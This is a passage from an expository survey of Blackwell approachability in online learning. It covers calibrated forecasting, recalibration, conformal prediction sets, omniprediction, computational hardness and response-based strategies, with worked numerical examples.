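so the average gradient has length at most √(L²/T + 2Lh/(ηT)). This is the calculation for keeping a running sum short, with an allowance for the rounds in which θₜ is close to the origin.

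### Converting between gradient equilibrium and approachability

An approachability algorithm can achieve gradient equilibrium if the payoff is −g and the target is the origin. The half-space condition holds for restorative losses because, for any direction u, the player can pick a decision of length h that points along u. A player who does not know h can pick a decision of length t in round t, which is long enough after at most about h rounds. The early mistakes do little harm, because wrong answers in m rounds raise the nearest-point strategy's bound of 2L/√T only by a factor of √(1 + 2m).

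The reverse conversion begins with a conic target C, and the player again uses the half-space oracle to turn directions into actions. An algorithm for gradient equilibrium proposes a vector xₜ, which may lie anywhere. The player takes the nearest point θₜ of the polar cone as the direction, plays the action that the oracle returns, and sees the payoff vₜ. The player then reports the gradient

−vₜ + nₜ,

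where nₜ has length 2|vₜ| and points from θₜ to xₜ, or is zero if the two coincide. This makes the artificial problem restorative with h = 0. The oracle ensures that θₜ·vₜ ≤ 0, and nₜ is long enough to outweigh the effect of −vₜ in the direction from θₜ to xₜ.

The vectors nₜ also show why the average payoff approaches C. Each nₜ lies in C, because the difference between a point and its nearest point in the polar cone always does, so the average of the nₜ lies in C too. Gradient equilibrium means that the average of −vₜ + nₜ tends to zero, so the average payoff gets arbitrarily close to the average of the nₜ. With gradient descent, its distance from C is at most 3L/√T. For other convex targets, the player can first add a coordinate, as Abernethy and colleagues do.

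Both kinds of learner bound the distance from the average payoff to the target, but they use different definitions of that distance. It is the smallest gap between the average and any point of the target, and an algorithm for gradient equilibrium bounds it by producing a nearby point. It is also the largest amount by which the average lies beyond the target in any direction, and a learner without regret bounds it by keeping that amount small in every direction.

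This explains how the algorithms can be interchangeable even though the goals are incomparable. A conversion builds a new problem for the borrowed algorithm, with its own decisions and losses, and translates each answer back, rather than running the algorithm on the original losses. In the earlier example with the loss |θ|, suppose a learner without regret chooses the directions while the player picks decisions of length t in round t. The learner has low regret in its own problem, and the player's average gradient tends to zero. But the player's decisions swing between large positive and large negative numbers, so the regret measured in the original losses is very large.

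Approachability also connects gradient equilibrium directly with regret, and with calibrated forecasting, for which Perchet proved a similar equivalence. In practice, this means a learner built from gradient descent for gradient equilibrium can use a step size of 1 in every problem. Its regret is still of order ‖Θ‖L√T, where L bounds the length of the cost vectors, but the learner does not require L or T as inputs. The step size does not matter because h is 0 and doubling every xₜ does not change its direction.

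Converting regret to approachability requires the extra coordinate. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* shows this by comparing rates in one dimension, where gradient descent achieves gradient equilibrium at the rate 1/T. No learner can guarantee average regret that low. If a learner picks numbers between −1 and 1 and an opponent sets each cost to −1 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, the learner's expected total cost is zero whatever it does, while the best fixed number in hindsight has an expected total cost of about −0.8√T. A conversion that kept the problem one-dimensional would give average regret of order 1/T, so no such conversion exists.

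## How does the theorem produce calibrated forecasts and reliable prediction sets?

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when she says "30 per cent", about 70 per cent of the days when she says "70 per cent", and so on for every forecast she uses. With Blackwell's theorem, she can be calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days without knowing anything about the weather, even if an opponent who knows her method picks the sequence.

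### Calibration on a grid

Suppose the forecaster takes every forecast from a finite grid of probabilities p₁, …, p_N. After T rounds, let nᵢ be the number of rounds in which she said pᵢ, and let ρᵢ be the fraction of those rounds in which the event happened. Her calibration error is

(n₁/T)|ρ₁ − p₁| + … + (n_N/T)|ρ_N − p_N|.

Suppose she said 30 per cent on 40 days out of 100 and it rained on 16 of them, and she said 70 per cent on the other 60 and it rained on 39. The frequencies are 0.4 and 0.65, so the error is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. Because of the weights nᵢ/T, a forecast that she has used only a few times adds little to the error, even if the observed frequency is far from the forecast.

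A grid of forecast values cannot match every frequency exactly, so the usual first goal is ε-calibration. This requires every probability to be within ε of some grid value and the long-run calibration error to be at most ε.

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule without randomness cannot guarantee a calibration error below ε when ε is small. Abernethy, in *B.A.T Review and Calibrated Forecasting*, gives a simple opponent that defeats her. The opponent works out her next forecast, makes the day dry if the forecast chance of rain is above 0.5, and makes it rain otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5, and the calibration error is also at least 0.5, however long the game lasts.

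The forecaster can avoid this problem by drawing each forecast at random. The opponent may know her probabilities but must choose the weather before seeing the draw. Announcing the mean of the draw would not help, because that is again a fixed rule. Tossing a coin to choose between 40 and 60 per cent also differs from forecasting 50 per cent, because outcomes are recorded separately for each forecast value.

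### The proof from Blackwell's theorem

Foster (1999) first derived calibration from approachability in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, although several other proofs of calibration already existed. Mannor and Stoltz (2009) reduced the argument to about ten lines in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*.

The payoff vector has one coordinate for each grid value. If the forecaster says pᵢ and the outcome is y, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, coordinate i is pᵢ − y and the others are 0. Coordinate i of the average payoff is then (nᵢ/T)(pᵢ − ρᵢ), so the absolute values of the average payoff's coordinates add up to the calibration error. The target S is the set of vectors for which this sum is at most ε. It is closed and convex, and with two grid values it is a small square with its corners on the axes.

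The response condition holds because, if the opponent makes it rain with probability q, the forecaster can reply with a grid value pᵢ within ε of q. The expected payoff then has a single non-zero coordinate, pᵢ − q, and therefore lies in S. By Blackwell's theorem S is approachable, so an ε-calibrated forecaster exists.

The same proof works for any finite number of outcomes. The grid then consists of probability distributions, and each grid point has a block of coordinates, with one coordinate per outcome.

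### Choosing between two neighbouring forecasts

The nearest-point strategy for this target requires a projection and a linear program in every round. Foster's own proof uses a different target, for which one can find the next forecast by hand. He divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and uses their midpoints as forecasts. Each forecast has two coordinates:

- The deficit is the amount by which ρᵢ falls below the interval's lower end, multiplied by nᵢ/T.
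- The excess is the amount by which ρᵢ rises above the interval's upper end, multiplied by nᵢ/T.

The target is the set of vectors with no positive coordinates, as in the regret problem. If some forecast has neither a positive deficit nor a positive excess, the forecaster uses it. This includes any forecast that she has never used. Otherwise she finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with an excess e and the upper with a deficit d, and says the lower one with probability d/(d + e) and the upper one with probability e/(d + e). (The paper's statement of the rule shifts the labels by one place, but its proof needs these probabilities.)

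Such a pair always exists when every forecast is off. A frequency cannot be below 0 or above 1, so the lowest forecast must have an excess and the highest a deficit. Some forecast with an excess must therefore be directly below one with a deficit on the grid.

Here is a record of 100 days with five possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Days used | Rainy days | Frequency | Interval | Excess | Deficit |
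|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.01 | – |
| 0.3 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.02 | – |
| 0.5 | 30 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | – | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | – | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.8 to 1 | – | 0.03 |

The excess at 0.3 and the deficit at 0.5 are adjacent, so the forecaster says 0.3 with probability 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, and 0.5 with probability 0.4.

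Rain would make the record worse if she has said 0.3 and better if she has said 0.5, and a dry day would do the opposite. The probabilities balance these effects. The two intervals meet at 0.4, so on a rainy day the excess coordinate for 0.3 receives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the deficit coordinate for 0.5 receives −0.6. Weighting these by the current excess and deficit and by the probabilities gives

0.6 × 0.02 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.

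On a dry day the signs change and the payoff of 0.6 becomes 0.4, so the result is again zero. This is the half-space condition for the nearest-point strategy.

In the long run, the calibration error falls to at most half the width of an interval, which is 0.1 in this example. With a fine grid, the two candidate forecasts are almost equal, and Foster remarks that the randomness only hides the last digit.

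### How fine should the grid be?

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but spreads the same rounds over more records. For yes-or-no events, each payoff has a single non-zero coordinate of size at most 1, so the average comes within order 1/√T of the target however fine the grid is. But that is a Euclidean distance, and the sum of N absolute values can be √N times as large. The calibration error is therefore at most about

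ε + C√(N/T)

for some constant C. Since N is of order 1/ε, the best choice of ε is of order T^(−1/3), and so is the resulting error.

With A possible outcomes, the grid needs on the order of ε^(−(A−1)) points. Mannor and Stoltz obtain the rate T^(−1/(A+1)), up to a logarithmic factor. The table gives the orders of magnitude for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

| Outcomes | Rate | Error | Grid points |
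|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(−1/3) | 0.01 | 100 |
| 3 | T^(−1/4) | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 5 | T^(−1/6) | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | T^(−1/11) | 0.28 | 81,000 |

A forecaster who does not know T can play in blocks, each twice as long as the last, and use a finer grid in each new block. Her calibration error then tends to zero.

### From calibration back to approachability

Perchet (2010), in *Calibration and Internal no-Regret with Partial Monitoring*, builds an approachability strategy from a calibrated forecaster, rather than deriving calibration from approachability. Let S be a closed convex set that satisfies the response condition. The player chooses a fine grid of the opponent's mixed actions and, for each grid point q, fixes a reply p with f(p, q) in S. In each round, a calibrated forecaster predicts the opponent's action, and the player uses the reply to that prediction.

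Calibration means that, over all the rounds with the same prediction q, the opponent's actions have frequencies close to q, unless those rounds are too few to matter. The average payoff over these rounds is therefore close to f(p, q), which is in S. Since S is convex, the overall average is also close to S, as in Perchet's strategy for hidden actions.

In the diagonal game, for example, a player who predicts that the opponent will play 1 with probability 0.3 also plays 1 with probability 0.3. Over the rounds with this prediction, the average payoff is near (0.3, 0.3).

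This turns the response condition directly into a strategy. The player never projects onto S or looks for a mixed action that works in a given direction, but the grid can be large. To get within ε of S when payoffs are at most 1 in size and the opponent has J actions, Perchet's construction uses up to (2/ε)^J grid points, or up to 8,000 for three actions and ε = 0.1. The distance beyond ε still falls like 1/√T, but with a constant that grows with the size of the grid.

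Following earlier work by Foster and Vohra, Perchet obtains the calibrated forecaster from a stronger form of no-regret learning. The forecaster's loss in each round is (pᵢ − y)². In the rounds where she said pᵢ, forecasting pⱼ instead would have reduced her total loss exactly when the average outcome ρᵢ is closer to pⱼ than to pᵢ. She has no internal regret if no such replacement would have reduced her loss. In that case, no forecast on the grid is closer to ρᵢ than pᵢ is, so she is calibrated up to the spacing of the grid. She can achieve this by approaching the set of vectors with no positive coordinates, so the problem of approaching any convex set reduces, up to ε, to approaching a set of this form.

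### Recalibrating an existing forecaster

Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* (Okoroafor, Sun and Kleinberg, 2024) gives the example of a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 50 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 0 per cent on dry days and 100 per cent on rainy ones. A third, who says 20 per cent on dry days and 80 per cent on rainy ones, has a calibration error of 0.2, but her forecasts are clearly more informative than the first forecaster's.

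Okoroafor and colleagues therefore start from an existing predictor, which may be badly calibrated, and adjust each prediction before announcing it. They want the announced forecasts to be calibrated and almost as accurate as the originals. They measure accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a loss such as squared error that a forecaster minimises in expectation by reporting the true probability. In the rain example, the third forecaster's average squared error is 0.04, whereas forecasting 50 per cent every day gives 0.25, so the accuracy requirement rules out ignoring the predictor.

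The vector payoff has the usual calibration coordinates plus one for the loss of the announced forecast minus the loss of the original prediction. With forecasts at multiples of 1/m, the target set allows a calibration error of 1/m but an extra loss of only a constant times 1/m². Under squared error, for example, if rain has probability q, the expected loss from announcing p is (p − q)² higher than from announcing q. This difference is at most 1/(4m²) when p is the multiple of 1/m nearest q.

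To get a usable algorithm, Okoroafor and colleagues also prove the half-space condition. The forecaster always uses one grid value or mixes two neighbouring ones, as in Foster's rule, and a binary search finds them in about log m steps. After T rounds, ignoring constants,

calibration error ≤ 1/m + √(m/T), and average extra loss ≤ 1/m² + √(m/T).

Increasing m lowers the bound on the calibration error but raises the bound on the extra loss. For T = 100,000, the bounds are about 0.043 and 0.022 with m = 46, and about 0.072 and 0.016 with m = 17. An earlier method by Kuleshov and Ermon ran a separate calibration algorithm for each range of the original predictions. It needed on the order of δ⁻⁴ rounds to bring the extra loss below δ, compared with δ^(−5/2) here. For δ = 0.1, δ⁻⁴ is 10,000 and δ^(−5/2) is about 300.

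The guarantee does not require the forecaster to make full use of the predictor. In the rain example, she could forecast perfectly by changing 20 per cent to 0 and 80 per cent to 100, but she only has to match the predictor's average loss of 0.04. Foster and Hart's "calibeating" uses a stricter benchmark, the loss that would remain after removing the predictor's calibration error. Their result covers only squared error and uses a weaker measure of calibration.

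### Forecasts of temperatures, wind and other quantities

*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) extends the method to outcomes in any compact space, such as a bounded range of temperatures. The forecast is now a whole probability distribution. Quantile calibration requires the outcome to fall below the forecast's median half the time, below its 10th percentile a tenth of the time, and so on. One can also require that the forecasts' means and variances match the data on average, or that the forecasts give the right average value for each decision someone might base on them.

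Each requirement becomes a vector payoff, with the origin as the target. Marx and Kuleshov need three conditions:

- The squared length of the payoff is at most some number B.
- The expected payoff is zero if nature draws the outcome from the forecast.
- The payoff changes continuously with the forecast.

For any direction, there is a forecast whose payoff has an inner product of zero or less with that direction, whatever the outcome. By the calculation for keeping a running sum short, the average payoff after T rounds has length at most √(B/T). Stacking several payoffs into one longer vector secures several kinds of calibration at once, and adding one coordinate per expert keeps the forecasts about as accurate as the best expert's.

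These forecasts need no randomness because the payoff is continuous. The argument that a fixed rule can always be defeated relies on scoring each forecast value separately. Against the opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, the forecaster can alternate between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent. Scored separately, both forecasts are badly wrong, since it always rains after the first and never after the second. A continuous payoff must score nearly equal forecasts almost as if they were the same, and in their combined record it rains half the time.

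Finding the right forecast can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. Marx and Kuleshov therefore propose a practical method, ORCA, which searches for a good forecast by gradient descent. ORCA does not guarantee calibration, because the search may fail, but the forecaster knows before each outcome whether the calibration error could get worse.

ORCA recalibrated four forecasting models on hourly wind generation in Texas in 2022 and on monthly sunspot counts, with 1,000 forecasts for each series. In the table, calibration error is the sum of squared errors over 99 quantiles, and forecast error is an average relative error of the forecast's mean. The last model in each group uses only the distribution of past outcomes as its forecast.

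| Data | Model | Calibration error, before → after | Forecast error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Gradient trees | 0.163 → 0.013 | 0.403 → 0.405 |
| Wind | Neural network | 0.142 → 0.083 | 0.353 → 0.397 |
| Wind | Hoeffding tree | 0.212 → 0.016 | 0.545 → 0.431 |
| Wind | Past outcomes | 0.126 → 0.017 | 0.545 → 0.391 |
| Sunspots | Gradient trees | 0.100 → 0.045 | 0.505 → 0.513 |
| Sunspots | Neural network | 0.048 → 0.042 | 0.447 → 0.453 |
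| Sunspots | Hoeffding tree | 0.072 → 0.040 | 0.432 → 0.479 |
| Sunspots | Past outcomes | 0.046 → 0.040 | 0.534 → 0.576 |

Calibration improved in all eight cases, though only slightly where it was already good. The forecast error rose in six cases, by more than 10 per cent in two of them (one, according to the paper's text). Isotonic recalibration, a standard method designed for fixed data sets, left a larger calibration error than ORCA in every case and roughly doubled the forecast error on the sunspot data. In a further simulation, recalibrated forecasts lowered the average loss of a wind farm operator who had to commit to the next day's output hour by hour and paid for deviations.

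### Prediction sets with a stated coverage

A forecaster may announce an interval instead of a full distribution, and promise that it will contain the outcome a certain fraction of the time. Conformal inference builds such intervals from the past errors of any prediction method. Suppose a temperature model's last nine errors were 1, 2, …, 9 degrees, and the interval may miss at most 25 per cent of the time. If the past errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that all their orderings are equally likely, the new error is equally likely to fall in each of the ten gaps below, between and above the old ones. An interval extending 8 degrees either side of the prediction therefore misses with probability 20 per cent, while one extending 7 degrees misses with probability 30 per cent, which is over the limit.

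This guarantee fails if the climate or the model's quality drifts. In 2021 Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. The coverage then converges to the stated level on any sequence of data, a case of the gradient equilibrium discussed in the previous section.

But coverage alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster could get 75% coverage by announcing the whole range of possible temperatures on three days out of four and an empty set on the fourth. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* therefore treats the problem as a game with two-dimensional payoffs, one dimension for coverage and one for interval length.

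In each round the player picks a miss rate a from the grid 0, 0.1, …, 1, which determines an interval. In the example, a = 0.2 gives 8 degrees either side, a = 0.1 gives 9, and a = 0 gives the largest possible error, L. The opponent's choice of outcome matters only through b, the smallest a whose interval misses it. The payoff is

(1 if b ≤ a and 0 otherwise, length of the interval).

The target is the rectangle of points whose first coordinate is at most the permitted miss rate α and whose second is at most some length ℓ. How small ℓ can be depends on the data. If the data are exchangeable, b is equally likely to take each value from 0.1 to 1, and the player can use the ordinary conformal interval. If an opponent picks the data, the guaranteed ℓ is 2L, the length of the widest interval, which places no useful limit on length.

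The player can use the proposed strategy without knowing which case applies. It follows Perchet's construction, with a calibrated forecaster predicting the distribution of b. The player then picks the largest a for which the predicted probability of a miss is at most α. Suppose the model deteriorates and every error now lies between 8 and 9 degrees. The old interval of 8 degrees always misses, but b is always 0.2. Once the forecasts reflect this, the player switches to 9 degrees.

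Coverage reaches the stated level on any data, because the forecasts are calibrated against any opponent. On exchangeable data, the average length also converges to that of the ordinary conformal interval, provided α is not a grid value. If α is on the grid, or if the data depart slightly from exchangeability, the limit is at most the next length up. According to the paper, no earlier strategy is known to have both properties. Gibbs and Candès's rule gives intervals that are too long on average on exchangeable data. The result on length is an example of opportunistic approachability, the ability to exploit an opponent that is not fully adversarial.

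These guarantees hold in the limit and do not specify a rate of convergence. With nine past errors, b has ten possible values, so the general bound for calibration is of order T^(−1/11), or 0.28 after a million rounds. With 99 past errors, it is of order T^(−1/101). A forecaster may do much better on ordinary data, but these worst-case bounds are too weak to provide assurance over a realistic number of rounds.

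### Several targets at once

Recalibration already combined two goals, which had to be shown compatible because a player may be able to approach each of two sets but not both with the same actions. In the simplest case, the player picks a number between 0 and 1 that is the payoff in two games, and the target is {0} in one game and {1} in the other.

*Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* gives a sufficient condition for approaching several target sets at once. For any choice of a half-space containing each target, and any weights that add up to 1, the player must have an action that satisfies the weighted average of the half-space inequalities, whatever the opponent does. This amounts to Blackwell's half-space condition for the combined target, but this form lets the player run a separate online learner for each target and combine the learners'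 directions into a single action.

The application is omniprediction, in which one predictor has to serve people with different losses. A farmer and a concert organiser, for instance, both use the chance of rain, but a wrong decision costs them different amounts. Each person takes the action that would minimise their own loss if the prediction were true. An omnipredictor ensures that, for every loss in a given family, these actions do almost as well as the best rule for that loss in a fixed comparison class.

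Two properties are enough. Calibration ensures that the loss people expect from their chosen actions is right on average. Multiaccuracy requires the prediction errors to average out to about zero when weighted by any of a family of functions of the input data, and it ensures that the expected loss of each comparison rule is right on average too. For any loss and any comparison rule, this gives

actual loss of the chosen action ≈ its expected loss ≤ expected loss of the comparison rule ≈ its actual loss.

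The middle inequality holds because people choose the action that looks best under the prediction.

The two properties are compatible because both concern the prediction minus the outcome. If the opponent draws the outcome from a known distribution, predicting that distribution makes the expected error zero in every coordinate of both payoffs, so the same reply works for both targets. The minimax theorem then guarantees that a suitable action exists for any half-spaces and weights, and a linear program finds it.

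With k classes, the resulting algorithm needs on the order of k·ε^(−(k+1)) examples to come within ε of the best linear comparison rule, for a wide family of losses that includes squared error and cross-entropy. An earlier method needed about ε^(−(4k+2)) examples and allowed only finitely many comparison rules. With three classes and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 30,000 examples compared with 10¹⁴ for the earlier method. The number of examples the new algorithm needs does not depend on the number of input features.

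The exponent k + 1 is the same as for calibration alone, and some exponential growth in k is unavoidable for any method that relies on calibration and multiaccuracy. Algorithms from 2025 calibrate multiclass forecasts in a number of rounds polynomial in k for a fixed ε, though exponential in a power of 1/ε. Because these algorithms do not use approachability, it is hard to add the multiaccuracy requirement.

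## What must the player compute, and when can it beat the worst case?

In every round, a player using the nearest-point strategy must project onto S and solve a game with single-number payoffs. Before the first round, the player may also want to know whether S is approachable.

The single-number game is the easiest of the three problems. With finitely many actions, it is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Finding the nearest point is also easy if S is a polytope with a short list of corners or inequalities, but it can be hard if S is described only indirectly, such as "the convex hull of all good outcomes". Deciding whether S is approachable is hard even when S is a single point.

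### Deciding whether a set is approachable

Suppose the target is the origin. By the response condition and the separation property, the opponent can exclude it exactly when there are a direction u and a mixed action q with

u·f(a, q) > 0 for every action a of the player.

These inequalities are linear in q for a fixed u, and linear in u for a fixed q. When both are unknown, each inequality contains products of unknowns, so linear programming no longer applies. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Approachability in repeated games*, prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, including 3-SAT.

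The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a game. The vector u has one entry for each variable and one for its negation. A satisfying assignment gives the value 10 to the true member of each pair and 1 to the false member, so each pair adds up to 11. Each clause becomes the inequality that the entries for its three terms add up to more than 11. Their sum is at least 12 if any term is true and 3 if all three are false. To stop the opponent from cheating by making both entries in a pair large, another inequality for each variable requires a weighted average of the two entries, with weights taken from the probabilities in q, to be below 11/3. At least one of the two entries must then be small.

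The problem is still NP-hard if the target is the set of vectors with no negative entries, as when the player has a minimum requirement for each entry. If the opponent sees the player's action before choosing, then to exclude the origin the opponent needs one answer to each action such that the convex hull of the resulting payoffs does not contain the origin. This is the condition for losing selections in Minkowski games, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether such answers exist is NP-complete.

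As in Minkowski games, the difficulty comes from the dimension. For a fixed dimension d, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an approximate test with two tolerances, ε₁ < ε₂. For each direction in a finite grid, the test uses linear programs to check whether the opponent has a mixed action that keeps the payoff more than ε₁ beyond S in that direction. If the opponent has one for any grid direction, the set of points within ε₁ of S is excludable. Otherwise, the set of points within ε₂ of S is approachable, because the gap between the tolerances covers the error from rounding a direction to the grid. The number of directions grows like (1/(ε₂ − ε₁))^d. For a gap of 0.1 and ignoring constants, that is 100 directions in the plane and 10 billion in ten dimensions. Repeating the test with closer tolerances brackets δ*, the smallest distance from S that the player can guarantee.

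Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2016) explain in *Approachability in Unknown Games* how the player can approach a set without being able to find out whether it is approachable. The nearest-point strategy brings the average to within δ* of S without computing δ*. If the average ends up in S, either S is approachable or this opponent failed to exclude it, and the player cannot tell which from the record of play.

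### Replying instead of projecting

Bernstein and Shimkin (2013), in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, give a strategy that uses the response condition directly instead of projecting onto S. The only description of S the player needs is a rule that gives, for each mixed action q of the opponent, a reply p with f(p, q) in S.

The player tracks a discrepancy Δ, the sum of the payoffs so far minus the sum of points of S chosen along the way. Each round has four steps.

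1. Solve the game with the single-number payoff Δ·f(p, q), which the player wants to be small. The solution consists of an optimal mixed action p for the player and an optimal mixed action q̃ for the opponent.
2. Find a reply p̃ to q̃. The point s = f(p̃, q̃) is in S.
3. Play p and observe the opponent's action b.
4. Add f(p, b) − s to Δ.

In the earlier two-by-two game, f(p, q) = (pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)), S is the segment from (0, 0) to (1/4, 1/4), and the reply to q is 1 − q. If the payoffs add up to (0.5, 1) after two rounds and the chosen points of S add up to (0.25, 0.25), then Δ = (0.25, 0.75). The single-number payoff is then 0.25 if both players play 1, 0.75 if both play 0, and 0 otherwise. In this game, it is optimal for each player to play 1 with probability 3/4. The reply to q̃ = 3/4 is p̃ = 1/4, which gives s = (0.1875, 0.1875).

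The player now plays 1 with probability 3/4, not 1/4. If the opponent plays 1, the expected payoff is (0.75, 0), and Δ changes by (0.5625, −0.1875). This change is perpendicular to the old Δ, since 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.75 × 0.1875. The new Δ is (0.8125, 0.5625), so the average payoff after three rounds is at distance about 0.33 from the average of the chosen points.

The discrepancy stays small for the usual reason. Since p is optimal, Δ·f(p, b) is at most the value of the single-number game. Since q̃ is optimal for the opponent, no reply to it can push the payoff below that value, so Δ·s is at least the value. Therefore

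Δ·(f(p, b) − s) ≤ 0,

and |Δ|² grows by at most ρ² in each round, where ρ is the greatest distance between two payoffs. After T rounds, the average payoff is within ρ/√T of the average of the chosen points, which is in S because S is convex.

The mixed action q̃ is the opponent's best choice in an imaginary game, and the real opponent may never play anything like it. Because q̃ is not a forecast, the player does not need the large grid of predictions that Perchet's calibrated forecasts require.

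Replies are easier to compute than projections when the target comes from an optimisation problem. Suppose a firm spreads jobs over several machines and cares only about the load on the busiest one. It wants to do as well as the best fixed division of the jobs, given the mix that actually arrived. For a known mix, the reply is the best division, which can be found by solving an ordinary optimisation problem. Projecting means finding the nearest point among all pairs of a load vector and a job mix for which the loads are good enough, and this set may have no simple description. Bernstein and Shimkin also apply their strategy to regret with side constraints, where replies are again easier to compute than projections.

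If the set of good outcomes is not convex, the chosen points are still in it, but their average is only guaranteed to be in its convex hull. If S is not approachable, the player can use the reply that comes closest to S, and the average ends up within δ* of S.

### Actions that can be optimised only approximately

Even the single-number game can be hard if the players have too many actions to list. For instance, an action may be a round trip through every city on a map, and finding the shortest such trip is NP-hard. In *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, Garber and Massalha (2025) study what a player can guarantee with algorithms that find only approximately optimal actions.

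In this game, the payoffs are losses. The actions and losses are vectors with no negative entries, and the loss is linear in each player's action. Given any non-negative weights, the player's algorithm returns an action whose weighted sum is at most α times the minimum, where α ≥ 1. A second algorithm returns an action for the opponent whose weighted sum is at least β times the maximum, where β ≤ 1.

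A player who can find actions only through an approximation algorithm cannot always approach αS, the target scaled up by the approximation factor. In one example, the player picks a number x between 1 and α, the opponent has only one action, and the loss is (x, 1). The target S is the single point (1, 1), which the player could reach by always picking 1. An algorithm that always returns x = α satisfies the approximation guarantee, but a player who relies on it gets the loss (α, 1) in every round. This loss is in neither S nor αS, which is the single point (α, α).

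However, (α, 1) is no worse than (α, α) in either coordinate. Garber and Massalha therefore assume monotone preferences, meaning that the player never minds a smaller loss in any coordinate. The new target is the downward closure of (α/β)S, which contains every vector that is at most α/β times some point of S in every coordinate. If S is bounded and approachable, the player can approach this larger set at the rate 1/√T. With α = 2 and β = 0.8, for example, the average loss gets close to a vector no worse than 2.5 times an acceptable one.

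The player chooses directions with an online learner, as in Shimkin's method, but has no exact half-space oracle to turn them into actions. Garber and Massalha's substitute returns two vectors, x and s. The vector x has almost the guarantee that an optimal action would have in a game with suitably scaled action sets, but it may not be a valid action. The vector s is a valid action and is no larger than x in any coordinate. The player uses s, and because the losses are linear with no negative terms, the losses from s are no larger in any coordinate than those x would have produced.

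Over T rounds, this takes on the order of T² calls to the approximation algorithm if only one player's actions need approximation. If both players' actions do, it takes on the order of T³ calls to the player's algorithm and T² to the opponent's. Ignoring constants, a thousand rounds would then take a billion calls to the player's algorithm. The method also requires an exact algorithm for maximising linear functions over S.

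### Aiming for the best target in hindsight

The guarantees so far are for the worst opponent. In regret problems, the benchmark depends on how the opponent actually played. For a general target S, the player would similarly like to bring the average payoff as close to S as the best fixed mixed action would have done over the same T rounds.

Mannor and colleagues show that this is impossible in general. In one of their examples, the player has two actions, suffers two kinds of loss, and wants to keep the larger of the two average losses small. The opponent uses one pair of loss vectors for a long first phase and another pair for a second phase of the same length.

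| | Loss in phase 1 | Loss in phase 2 | Average if used throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| Second action | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) |

During phase 1, the best choice in hindsight is to always play the first action, with a larger loss of 4. A player who wants to match it must use the first action nearly all the time, because phase 1 might go on forever. But after phase 2, the best choice in hindsight is to always play the second action, with a larger loss of 2.5. The player averages (3, 4) in the first half, and the first kind of loss cannot average less than 4 in the second half. The first average loss is therefore at least 3.5, 1 more than the benchmark. The opponent can repeat the pattern with longer and longer phases, so the gap keeps returning.

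When losses are single numbers, no-regret strategies match the best fixed action. Vector losses make this harder because two bad losses, such as (0, 5) and (5, 0), can have a good average. The second action helps only if phase 2 comes, and the player cannot know in time whether it will.

One way to weaken the goal is to replace the set of good outcomes with its convex hull, as the response-based strategy does. In this example, the hull allows a larger loss of 4 whatever the opponent does. This goal is too weak, since a player who always uses the first action ends up with 3.5 after the two phases.

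Mannor and colleagues give a strategy with a benchmark between the two. The player chooses a response rule Ψ, which assigns a mixed action to each possible list of average payoff vectors, one vector per action. The benchmark player divides the game into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … rounds, learns each block's average vectors in advance, and plays Ψ's reply to them throughout the block. The real player gets the same average payoff, up to an error of order T^(−1/4). If Ψ picks the best reply to each block, the benchmark player in the example uses the first action in both phases and averages (3.5, 3.5), so its larger loss is 3.5. This is lower than 4 because the vectors are averaged before taking the larger entry.

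The strategy works as follows. At the start of block n, the player computes the discrepancy δ, which is the total payoff so far minus the benchmark's total. During the block, the player runs a fresh no-regret algorithm on single-number payoffs, namely the inner products of the payoff vectors with −δ. The inner product of δ with the block's change in discrepancy is then at most the regret, which is of order |δ|√n. The squared length of the change itself is of order n², so

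|δ|² grows by at most the order of |δ|√n + n² in block n.

This keeps |δ| on the order of n^(3/2). After n blocks, T is about n²/2, so |δ|/T is on the order of T^(−1/4). In 10,000 rounds, the player completes 140 blocks.

Unlike the nearest-point strategy, this one works in an unknown game, where the player has no table of payoffs and does not even know how large they can be. The player only needs to see the payoff vectors of all actions after each round. If the benchmark changes smoothly with the average payoffs, standard estimation methods also cover the case in which the player sees only the vector for the action played. S need not be convex, and the player never projects onto it. Mannor and colleagues show that no strategy can follow a blockwise benchmark of this kind at a faster rate. A strategy with the rate 1/√T exists for the resulting target, but their proof is not constructive,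 and the strategy might require far too much computation to use.

The best reply to each block is not always the best choice of Ψ. In a second example, payoffs are numbers between −1 and 1 and the target is 0. When both actions have an average payoff of 0, the best-reply rule guarantees an average within 1/3 of the target, whereas a player who always mixes the two actions equally gets exactly 0. Mannor and colleagues do not have a general method for finding the best Ψ.

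### Opportunistic approachability

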